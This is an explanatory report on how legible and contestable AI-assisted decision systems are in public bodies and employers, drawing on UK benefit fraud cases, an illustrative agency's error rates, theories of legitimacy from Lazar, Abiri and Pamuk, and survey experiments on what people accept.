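# Legibility and contestability of AI systems within human institutions

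## What changes when an institution decides by machine

Legibility is how far a given audience can understand a system's rules and decisions well enough to anticipate, check and use them. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an institution's decision, or the rule behind it, and have it changed. Neither idea began with computers, since a tax office that keeps paper files can also confuse people. They have become a field of study because courts, benefit offices, employers and online platforms now let AI systems make or shape decisions about people. Many of these systems use machine learning, so they apply patterns extracted from past cases rather than rules written by officials. *Beyond Transparency*, by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, cites a 2020 survey in which 45% of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning.

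### From the data to the appeal

An institution that decides about people usually wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the process such an institution uses instead. It collects features, which are recorded facts, such as income or address, that correlate with what it wants to know. A model uses the recorded facts x̃ about a person to estimate a probability p̂(x̃). The system flags the claim if p̂(x̃) is greater than a threshold τ; otherwise, the claim passes.

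The result can be wrong for different reasons. The record may contain a mistake, or the model may estimate badly from a correct record. Both may also be sound and the person may be an exception, an honest claimant whose circumstances resemble those of people who were not entitled. Better data and better modelling reduce mistakes in the record and in the estimate. Exceptions remain as long as the features do not fully determine who is entitled, and the threshold sets how many of them the institution will tolerate. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as an ethical choice. With τ at 0.2, an office will act on a claim even when almost four in five claims like it are sound, and no technical property of the model makes 0.2 the right number.

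Some systems produce text instead of a score. A language model may summarise a claimant's file for a caseworker, or draft the letter that goes out. There may then be no number, and the threshold depends on how the caseworker reads the summary, which makes it harder to find and to argue about.

Institutions differ considerably in what they do once a case crosses a model's threshold. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers advances on the first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and made 1.4 million of them in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes a classifier that assesses the risk of each request before any money is paid. A human agent then decides whether to refuse a flagged request. Over three years, agents rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified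 as high-risk, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, put the steps in another order, stopping claimants' payments before an official judged their cases. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the operation, which used no learned model. The Home Office matched claimants' names against passenger data and sent HMRC those who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. HMRC then opened an enquiry, suspended payment immediately and posted a letter asking for evidence of residence. Claimants could send evidence and afterwards ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" (a second look by the same authority) or appeal.

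The two cases suggest that automation moves much of the judgement from an official considering one person's file to choices about data, thresholds and checks, each of which applies to everyone at once. In its 2024 pilot, HMRC first checked for evidence of continuing employment in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. In May 2025, a workshop of operational and policy staff moved this check to the end of the process. The matching also came to cover five years of travel instead of one, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. In the National Audit Office's analysis, 38% of the cases investigated were confirmed as ineligible, while 59% turned out to be eligible or dropped out because of employment checks. According to its press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child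 benefit fraud*, over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning.

### Who has to read it

People encounter the system at different steps and need to read different things. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, often sees only the decision letter, while an auditor, who examines the system from outside the organisation that runs it, may never look at one.

| Reader | Where they meet the system | What they need to be able to read |
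|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The letter | Which record and which rule stopped the payment, and what evidence would restore it |
| Caseworker | The flag or the summary | What the score covers, how often flags are wrong, which facts the data leave out |
| Reviewer | The appeal | The record as it stood on the day, and what the caseworker added to it |
| Auditor | The whole run of decisions | Data, thresholds, outcomes, and a log of who changed what |
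| Court | A disputed case or a disputed rule | Whether the rule has a basis in law and whether the institution followed it |
| Public | Published information | What the system is for, who chose its aim, and who bears its mistakes |

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on the regulation of public sector AI, says a good explanation should adapt to its reader's expertise and objectives. It also notes that many policy texts require explanations without specifying whether they should cover the whole system or a single decision, or whether they should come before or after the decision.

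In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that ordinary people cannot reasonably assess whether a model is reliable, because they would need statistical and computational training. Experts should produce the evidence through documentation, testing and monitoring, and the public is entitled to assurance that this evidence exists and meets a proper standard. This already happens to some extent. When the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the United Kingdom, examined the advances model, it drew on DWP's own fairness assessment and on assurances from other bodies, including a National Audit Office report on the department's accounts.

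Pamuk objects that officials often do not understand the systems they use, so the experts who interpret them tend to come from outside firms, sometimes the same firms that built the tools. These experts gain power over both officials and the public, and it is unclear to whom they answer. Her objection shows that an expert's assurance is worth little to a reader who cannot tell whether the expert is independent. It does not show, and she does not claim, that laypeople could do without experts.

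Pamuk separates several things an institution might have to justify: the outcome in one case, the rule, the choice of what the system should optimise, the quality of its training, and its effects on society. A claimant whose payment has stopped most urgently needs a justification of the outcome in their own case, and expert assurance that the model performs well on average does not provide one.

### An invented agency

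A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are ineligible. Its system flags 5,000 claims, and payment stops when a claim is flagged.

| Illustrative figures | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 94,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Three ratios give very different impressions of this system. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are ineligible, is 1,500 of 5,000, or 30%. Recall, the share of ineligible claims that the system flags, is 1,500 of 2,000, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of eligible claims that the system flags, is 3,500 of 98,000, or about 3.6%.

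The agency could therefore announce that it leaves more than 96% of eligible claimants alone, and a lawyer for the people in the top row could reply that 70% of the flags are wrong. Both would be right, because eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more wrong flags than right ones. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, since the system classifies 96,000 claims (96%) correctly, while a system that flagged nobody would score 98%. None of these totals shows whether the wrong flags fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

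HMRC's pilot followed a similar pattern, although its flags were right more often. From a random sample of 200,000 claimants, HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 and assessed 61% of those as ineligible. The other 1,400 or so were less than 1% of the sample but well over a third of the people who lost payments. The 61% may also include some eligible claimants, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter.

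The table's figure of 500 missed ineligible claims is much easier to supply for an invented agency than for a real one. An institution that investigates only flagged claims learns its system's precision but not how many ineligible claims the system missed. To estimate that number, the institution would have to investigate a random sample of the claims its system let through.

### Telling the terms apart

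Transparency is disclosure of information about a system, whether or not anyone can use that information. If the invented agency published every parameter of its model, it would be about as transparent as it could be, but a claimant whose payment had stopped would be no better able to say why. Pamuk objects that this sort of disclosure gives the public too much technical detail and too little of the explanation a layperson would need to interpret it. Legibility can also exist without transparency. An adviser at a welfare charity who has seen several hundred of the agency's letters may be able to predict quite well which claims it will flag, even though the agency has disclosed nothing. The system is partly legible to her, though not to a new claimant.

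A legible rule may still be impossible to contest. Anyone can understand that payment stops after 12 weeks abroad, but if the agency misapplies the rule and nobody has the power to reopen the case, understanding it does not help the claimant. A successful challenge also does not always require legibility. In the autumn of 2025, after complaints, HMRC began to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. A caller could get her payments restored without learning how the Home Office had matched her records.

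Recourse here means what a person could change about their own situation to get a different result. It does not include appeals, as it would in everyday English. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Knowing this helps with the next application, whereas contesting a decision means trying to change one already made. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the decision is valid, while contestability starts from the possibility that it is not.

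An institution can offer recourse while refusing all challenge. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as move house or undergo treatment, but does not let them question whether these changes have anything to do with the child's safety. Even if the advice works, the parents remain subject to a rule they cannot examine. Conversely, a claimant may have good grounds for a challenge but no recourse. Passenger data record an intention to travel, so someone who cancelled a trip can appear to have left the country. She needs the record corrected, and nothing she could change in her own life would do that.

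Definitions of contestability differ in ways that matter in practice. Huang and Grote consider a decision contestable if the person subject to it learns enough to support a demand for its reversal. This is a useful test of an explanation, but it seems too narrow as a test of an institution, since a person can have excellent grounds for reversal and find nobody obliged to consider them. *Two Means to an End Goal* uses the term more broadly, to cover challenges by operators and third parties as well as decision subjects, and includes audits and control over input data among the means of contesting decisions.

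### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the lack of legibility. Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces it to three sources: the complexity of machine learning, deliberate secrecy, and the reader's lack of training. Each source calls for a different remedy, and institutions often apply the wrong one.

Publishing a complex model does not enable even a trained reader to understand its decisions. The model may contain thousands or millions of parameters, and a person who inspects all of them will still not see why it gave one claimant a high score.

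Secrecy is a choice that the institution can reverse. Pamuk describes the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, which uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The department gave students no evidence or grounds and did not explain what part the tool played. Institutions sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the privacy of people in the data and keeping claimants from learning to evade the rule.

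Lack of training can be a problem for an institution's staff as well as for the public. HMRC moved its employment check because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it judged the records too difficult for temporary staff to interpret. The records were not secret or produced by machine learning, but the staff who now had to read them could not understand them, and eligible claimants lost payments as a result. Training might have helped those staff, but disclosure would not have.

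### Legibility in the other direction

"Legibility" also has an older use, which refers to how easily a state can get information about its people. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility a central problem in statecraft. Premodern rulers knew very little about who their subjects were, what they owned or where they lived. Permanent surnames, land surveys, population registers and standard measures made people easier to count, tax and conscript.

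Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) uses the example of a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names suit the residents, but several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77". Scott sees uses for this kind of simplification, which delivering welfare benefits also requires, but he is concerned about what it leaves out and what it changes. When France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them, and their health suffered for generations.

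*Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017) reverses Scott's sense of legibility, so that the algorithm has to be readable by the individuals it concerns. Both senses of legibility involve the input data. To assess a claim by machine, an institution must first reduce the claimant to entries it can process, and some of the errors that people later contest arise in that reduction. Passenger data made Child Benefit claimants legible to HMRC in Scott's sense, but it did not cover the land border on the island of Ireland, so Northern Ireland residents who flew out and came home through the Republic appeared never to have returned. HMRC removed Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland from the second rollout, which began in March 2026.

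## Deciding what the institution owes the people it decides about

When HMRC suspended a claimant's Child Benefit, it sent her a letter, asked for evidence and offered an appeal. Whether it owed her more depends on what makes an institution's power over people legitimate. Some writers judge this by whether the public can check how the institution uses its power, others by whether the people subject to that power accept it, and others only by whether the institution's decisions are accurate and open to review.

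Much of this literature uses "legitimacy" to mean both that an exercise of power is morally rightful and that the people governed believe it is. Here, "legitimacy" means only the first, and "recognition" means the second. An agency can have one without the other, since people sometimes distrust a scrupulous agency and trust a corrupt one.

### Power that the public can check

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. He thinks AI concentrates it. COMPAS, a privately owned tool, predicts reoffending and informs detention decisions in many American jurisdictions. The head of the company that owns it could affect bail decisions in dozens of them by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness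 to another. His argument has four steps:

1. Power over people is permissible only if those who hold it use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it. An overwhelmingly important end can occasionally excuse a failure in the other two respects.
2. Using power in the right way means keeping within set limits, treating like cases alike under public rules, and answering to people who can challenge decisions. The right to use it comes from authorisation by the people subject to it, typically through democratic processes.
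3. Power meets the conditions in step 2 only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that it does. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
4. They can find out only if the powerful are able to explain how they decide, including what their software contributes.

The third step is the controversial one. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables, chosen at random by a computer, and keeps no record of their names. A passer-by ordered to pick up litter cannot tell a constable from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has given its constables no authority. The case shows that people must be able to verify who holds an office, but it gives less support to the claim that they must be able to check how the office-holder reasons. Lazar bases that claim on social equality and self-government. He argues that people who cannot tell whether they are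 being treated as equals do not really stand as equals. He also argues that a person who runs her life by horoscopes may do well by luck, but governs herself less than someone who understands her own choices, and he thinks the same holds for a community.

Lazar argues that institutions owe these explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person the decision is about. An institution therefore need not explain every decision as it makes it, but it must be able to do so on demand, and an account of the whole system may be enough. Where publishing the explanation would help people cheat, the institution can give it to elected representatives in private.

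For the invented agency, this would mostly mean keeping the right records. The agency would have to show which rule turns a flag into a stopped payment, which law permits that rule, what data the model learned from, and whether an equally accurate model would have flagged different people. It would also have to name whoever decided that 3,500 eligible claimants should lose payments so that it could catch 1,500 ineligible ones (illustrative figures), and trace that person's authority back to the legislature. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that it averaged people's incomes, which the government had no legal right to do, and people could see that problem without understanding the code.

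Employers and platforms are harder cases. Lazar thinks the community merely permits an ordinary company to exercise power, so only some of these standards bind it. A platform that enforces copyright law on the state's behalf is doing a public job and must meet much the same standards as a public body. He doubts that clicking "I agree" changes this, because leaving the digital world is too burdensome to be a reasonable alternative.

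### Power that people accept

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" for what this report calls recognition. He argues that people judge power not only by its results but also by whether it follows rules they know, gives reasons they can follow and allows challenges. Voluntary compliance and durable policy depend on that judgement. Law cannot produce recognition directly but can create conditions in which it is likely to form, so he argues that regulators should pursue it as a separate aim alongside safety and accuracy. His main evidence is that the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for social media, even though the platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise.

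Abiri distinguishes two ways law can help. "Thin" legality consists of the forms of law, such as published and stable rules that apply only to future conduct, consistent application, and professional routines. "Thick" legality also requires that the rules come from the political community, which receives reasons for them and can contest them. The invented agency would achieve thin legality by publishing its rulebook, numbering each version and applying it evenly. For thick legality, a legislature or a public rulemaking process would have to adopt the rulebook. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, shows the difference. Its procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but they cannot justify Meta's power to make those decisions.

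He derives three principles from this:

- **Integration** means making the rules where people already expect rules to be made. The agency would adopt its threshold through a public procedure, revise it on a schedule, and answer petitions to change it.
- **Familiarity** means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people in that country already know how to read. Abiri's test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, grasp what the tool does and foresee outcomes well enough to act.
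- **Contestation** means a credible second look. A claimant must be able to see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. Reviewers need access to the system's records, and the agency's silence should not count as a refusal.

If an agency cannot explain how its model reached a score, Abiri would instead accept stable published principles, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a dependable route to review.

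### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk is suspicious of explanations that look helpful, such as counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have led to a different decision. An applicant might be told that she needs more money in the bank to receive a residence permit. If the advice is correct, she gains the power to get her permit. But she must take it on trust, because she cannot see which other changes would have worked or whether whoever selected this one had her interests in mind. If she badly needs the permit, she has little choice but to comply, so the state also gains power over her. The explanation also implies that the problem lies with her, and each person who complies confirms the model's pattern, which makes the system harder to reform.

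Pamuk does not think disclosure solves the problem either. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) restates the usual argument that disclosure makes accountability possible and builds trust. Pamuk replies that an institution does not share power by releasing information that it knows its audience cannot evaluate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about a tool that scores the risk of maltreatment for children referred to its child welfare service. It published data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and the families most affected never heard county officials defend its aims in a public forum.

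In her view, the institution owes the public a system-level justification. Officials must explain what the system is for, why it optimises what it does, how well its training served that purpose, and who gains and loses. Political debate, rather than existing statutes, should set the standards for judging their answer, because a new model redistributes burdens much as a new benefits policy would.

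Pamuk's best case is the British government's attempt to assign A-level grades, which largely decide university entry, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The government used a formula (not a learned model) that drew on each school's past results, and almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools lost most. Pamuk argues that the formula was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it would have passed Lazar's procedural tests. The public still rejected it once officials had explained their choices, and two senior officials left their posts.

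This objection is only partly fair to Lazar. He also requires institutions to reveal the value judgements hidden in a system's design so that people can object to them. The decision to limit grade inflation, even though this disadvantaged strong students in weaker schools, was one of those judgements. Still, Pamuk is right that a checklist of legal requirements would not have caught it. Under her account, a minister would have to defend the invented agency's system at a public hearing, and explain why it was acceptable to stop 3,500 payments wrongly in order to stop 1,500 correctly.

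That hearing would not help a claimant whose rent is due on Friday. Pamuk accepts that courts and existing procedures should keep protecting individuals, but her argument focuses on the system. Individual explanations still matter. She objects to explanations that tell people how to comply. A statement of reasons, which explains a single decision to the decision subject, can instead name the record and the rule behind the decision. That gives the claimant something to dispute and makes her less dependent on the agency's goodwill.

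### Accuracy and the charge of a double standard

Other writers think institutions can meet their obligations with much less. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning satisfies the law's demands for transparency. They say governments can do this while gaining accuracy, efficiency and potentially even legitimacy. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that the alternative is human officials, whose errors and biases are well documented and have sometimes led to major tragedies. The boldest form of the resulting performance view holds that people can reasonably ask only for accurate decisions with reviewable outcomes.

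The view has force. Suppose, again for illustration, that before the invented agency had its system, officials stopped 5,000 claims a year on their own judgement and were wrong about 4,000. The system stops the same number and is wrong about 3,500. If the agency went back to relying on officials, another 500 eligible people a year would lose their payments, and knowing that a human had made the mistake might not console them.

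However, the agency will learn that the 3,500 were eligible only if claimants can challenge its decisions and it records the results honestly. An agency that counts everyone who fails to answer a letter as ineligible, as HMRC did, may overstate its accuracy. The performance view therefore relies on measurements that depend on contestability.

Lazar also responds to a common argument from defenders of accuracy, that a patient would prefer an unexplained treatment that works to an explained one that works less well. He answers that in medicine, trials can verify the treatment, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. All three conditions are often missing when a government or a platform makes predictions about people. He also objects that the same argument would equally excuse a wise dictator.

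The charge of a double standard is a separate argument. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics expect too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument in two premises before attacking it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
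2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The first premise is plausible if transparency means access to what happens inside a brain or a model, but institutions rarely need that access. As Lazar points out, an official can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her, without analysing her private motives. An institution that uses AI can in principle provide the same information, and asking it to do so holds human and AI decisions to the same standard.

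The second premise seems weaker still. If officials and machines are equally opaque, perhaps both should improve. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) also gives three reasons to hold machines to a higher standard: an algorithm repeats the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine it, and its scores allow exact tests. A person who scored 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can find out exactly what would have changed the result, if someone grants access. Scale matters most, because a badly chosen threshold at the invented agency affects all 100,000 claims, while a harsh caseworker affects only the claims she handles. Exact testing mainly shows that scrutinizing a machine can take little effort. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a higher standard for algorithms, though only in certain kinds of situation.

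### Can power be legitimate if nobody can see that it is?

*The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2023) poses a more fundamental challenge to Lazar's publicity requirement. Brinkmann argues that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate and that people of average abilities sometimes cannot discover such injustice, so they sometimes cannot discover that power is illegitimate. He describes a student of colour at a prejudiced elite college whose tutors are a little harsher with him than with others and whose classmates exclude him. The student drops out, and everyone, perhaps including him, concludes that he lacked talent. Many past societies were similarly blind to their own injustices, and Brinkmann sees no reason to think that ours are different.

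This argument shows that illegitimate power can escape detection, which Lazar can accept. His claim is that if power is legitimate, people must be able to tell that it is. Brinkmann challenges that claim too, suggesting that a government that dismantles patriarchy might have every right to rule over sexists who are in no position to see that it has that right. One could add that if hidden injustice looks just like justice to the people living with it, even the citizens of a just state could never be certain that they live in one.

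Lazar can reply that his requirement covers procedure and authority, and that the justice of the ends is a separate matter. Good records can settle whether an agency kept to its legal powers, but not whether its benefits system is just. This narrower scope makes the publicity requirement more defensible, but it also limits what an institution can claim for having met it. If the invented agency's wrong flags fell mainly on one group, each member would see only her own letter. Discovering the pattern would take statistical work that no ordinary citizen could do alone, and the agency could have followed its published rules throughout.

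Even if Brinkmann is right, there may be a duty to explain on other grounds. He himself finds it troubling to conscript a man into a just war when only top politicians and diplomats know why it is just. The state could still owe the conscript an explanation even though the war is just.

### Can an institution win recognition by show?

Recognition is a belief, so it can be mistaken. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) cites a definition of legitimacy as citizens' active belief, "whether warranted or not", that a claim to authority deserves respect. Research in China that Abiri discusses in the later article found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people more accepting even of online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

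So a show of legitimacy can work, at least for a time. Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish policies and set up review boards that change very little. He expects recognition built on form alone to be fragile, especially in democracies, because audiences eventually see through it. This assumes that audiences can find out what happens behind the procedure. If they cannot, Abiri's account has trouble explaining what is wrong with a successful deception. Lazar's account can explain it, because he requires a justified understanding of how power works, not just a feeling of understanding.

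Recognition therefore seems a poor measure of what an institution owes people, though it may well matter to whether the institution lasts. Abiri's practical proposals are stronger than the theory behind them. He asks for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. If the invented agency's register listed 20 reversals in a year when 3,500 eligible people lost payments (illustrative figures), a reader would have good reason to suspect that the appeals were ceremonial, even if claimants said they were satisfied.

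### Readable systems with bad aims

Even a perfectly readable system that does exactly what the agency wants can do harm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that following an operator's intentions perfectly can cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. The paper describes how aims degrade as they pass between levels. A user wants meaningful connection, the recommendation engine measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and the market looks at quarterly revenue. The same can happen with benefits. A legislature wants to support everyone who is entitled, the department turns this into reducing losses from fraud and error, and the agency's managers count stopped payments.

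Legibility would not correct any of this, and could sometimes make it worse. If the State Department told a student which phrases in her posts had led it to revoke her visa, the rule would become easier to understand and other students would learn what not to say. Pamuk uses this example to show that an explanation can tighten control over people's speech while leaving the visa policy itself unexamined. She wants the department to explain how it defined support for terrorism, whose speech it trained the tool on, and how it weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

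Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to work from structured accounts of what people value and why, so that an aim stays intact as it passes from citizen to agency and others can audit the justification. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical. In the meantime, an institution can at least publish the quantity its system optimises next to the purpose in the statute. Readers can then see how far the two have diverged, but someone with the power to change the aim still has to act on it.

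### Where the accounts agree and where they part

All the main accounts require the invented agency to explain in general terms how its system works, and to keep records good enough for someone else to check its decisions. They also rule out hiding the system's purpose from everyone or stopping payments with no possibility of review. Their other requirements differ.

| Account | Who must be able to judge | What the agency must add |
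|---|---|---|
| Lazar | Any reasonably competent citizen, sometimes through representatives | A trail from each choice to a person with authority to make it |
| Abiri | The people subject to the system | Publicly made rules, familiar language and an impartial second look |
| Pamuk | The public, through political debate | A defence of the system's aims and of who bears its costs |
| Performance view | Courts and reviewers | Evidence that it decides at least as well as officials did |

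The sharpest disagreement is over the standards an agency must meet. On the performance view, an agency has done enough if it meets existing legal requirements and outperforms its predecessors. Pamuk thinks the public may still reject a lawful and accurate system because it distributes burdens unfairly. The A-level case supports Pamuk's view, since neither a court nor an accuracy score would have settled whether the grades were fair.

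They also differ over whether each claimant is owed her own reasons. Abiri wants a letter for every serious decision, while Lazar would often accept an account of the system. HMRC's claimants could restore their payments by telephone without understanding the data match, because they knew they had to prove they lived in the UK. A claimant whom the invented agency flags for an unstated pattern in her records does not know what to prove. Both views support review, and if the agency owes her a review that could succeed, it also owes her enough of its reasons to use that review, even on the performance view.

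## Measuring what people will accept

Abiri expects people to recognise an institution's power when its rules look familiar and its decisions are open to challenge. This is a claim about beliefs, so researchers can test it by experiment. They describe an automated system to hundreds or thousands of people, vary the details at random, and compare the answers. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. The method is good at showing what matters to people who read a description, but it is a weaker guide to what they would do or tolerate in real life.

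### A choice between two hiring systems

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The descriptions covered who makes the decision and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%). They also covered which of four features the system had: an explanation, the option to choose human evaluation from the outset (an "opt-out"), a human re-review after rejection (an appeal), and an independent bias audit. All six attributes varied randomly and independently of one another.

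This design, called a conjoint experiment, separates the effects of features that may occur together in practice. For example, an employer that offers appeals might also have bought a better system. Respondents chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time. The two sets of systems were alike on average in every other respect, so the difference of 15.6 percentage points measures the effect of offering an appeal.

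| Change to the hiring system | Effect on how often people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| A human decides among applicants the AI lets through, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

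Having a human make the decision mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. But that comparison depends on the range of error rates the researchers chose. Each percentage point of error had an effect of about 1.4 points, so a cut from 30% to 25% would have looked about as valuable as a bias audit. The effects are also averages over people with weak and strong preferences, so they do not show what a majority would choose.

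The audit may have come last because it gives an individual applicant nothing to invoke. Its low rank does not measure its usefulness, since respondents could not know what an audit would find.

### Is an appeal worth more when mistakes are common?

Psychologists who study procedural justice suggest that people may value a fair procedure because it corrects mistakes or because it shows that the institution respects them. Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Out of 100 qualified applicants, a system with a 10% error rate wrongly rejects 10 and a system with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects 30, so appeals could help up to three times as many people under the less accurate system. If people want appeals to correct mistakes, they should want them more when mistakes are more common.

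The value of an appeal changed by only 0.1 percentage points between the lowest and the highest error rate, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to +2.2. The interval matters because a study can also fail to detect a difference if it is too small. Before examining the data, the researchers had published a plan that treated any change of less than five points as negligible, and the whole interval lies within that limit. The intervals for the opt-out and the bias audit do too.

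Human involvement did not pass this test. Its advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% contradicts the error-correction account, but it loses statistical significance under another common model, so it should probably not be relied on.

Wang and colleagues consider the results consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. They acknowledge that applicants may instead doubt that an appeal will work at an employer whose system makes so many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. A more mundane possibility is that respondents added up good and bad points without considering how they interact. Judging by the pay, the survey took about five minutes. Asked afterwards, 92% of respondents knew that the error rate had varied, and respondents clearly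 disliked errors, but working out what an appeal is worth at each error rate is a further step.

The researchers also conclude that better performance does not substitute for a right that applicants can invoke. This is true only in the sense that making the system more accurate did not make people care less about the appeal. The cut in errors moved choices by 28.5 points and the appeal by 15.6, so the average respondent would probably still prefer an accurate system without an appeal to an inaccurate one with it. The experiment also did not cover systems as accurate as the invented agency's, whose illustrative false-positive rate of 3.6% is well below any rate the respondents saw.

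### Trust, control and "failure by success"

Job applicants can at least look for another employer. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied decisions by the state, using principal-agent theory, which concerns what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully monitor. They propose that government AI may suffer from "failure by success":

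1. The government automates routine work. Services become faster and cheaper, and trust rises.
2. This encourages wider use of AI, and the government loses the staff who knew how to do the work.
3. The public becomes aware that it is hard to understand the decisions, to challenge them, or to go back to human officials. Trust and the sense of control fall.

To test this, they asked 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to read three vignettes, about tax, welfare and bail. Each vignette came in one of five versions. One described human officials, and another described an AI system and its benefits. The other three added a paragraph to the AI version about dependency, barriers to challenge, or opacity. Respondents then rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control, on scales from 1 to 7.

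| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and barriers to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Efficiency raised trust by half a point, but it also increased people's sense of having lost control by about a third of a point. An agency that surveyed only trust would have missed the second effect. Once people read about any of the three problems, trust fell by about a point, which left it lower than under human officials.

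The wording of the vignettes makes these numbers harder to interpret. In the tax vignette, the paragraph on barriers to challenge also mentions staff cuts and officials who approve whatever the AI proposes. It attributes important decisions to "an anonymous machine", and one of the questions about control then asks whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect the respondent's life. The paragraph on opacity includes accusations of bias and a manufacturer that refuses to disclose its rules. Each paragraph combines several faults in alarming language. All three had nearly the same effect, so respondents may have been reacting to the alarming language more than to the particular fault.

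The experiment also lacks two useful comparisons. No version described human officials whose decisions were equally hard to challenge, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad administration. It also didn't test an efficient AI system with a quick, effective appeal, which is what a conscientious agency would most want to know about. The version with human officials described slow services and careless mistakes, so the gain in trust is relative to a fairly poor service.

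Wuttke and colleagues describe their effects as robust across tax, welfare and bail, but their separate results for welfare are weaker. The efficient AI system raised trust by 0.67 points. Compared with human officials, the version with barriers to challenge lowered trust by 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.44 to +0.05), and the version with dependency lowered it by 0.24 (−0.49 to +0.01). Both intervals include zero, but opacity clearly lowered trust, by 0.40. For a benefits agency, barriers to challenge would cancel the trust gained through efficiency, but it is uncertain whether they would leave the agency less trusted than before it automated.

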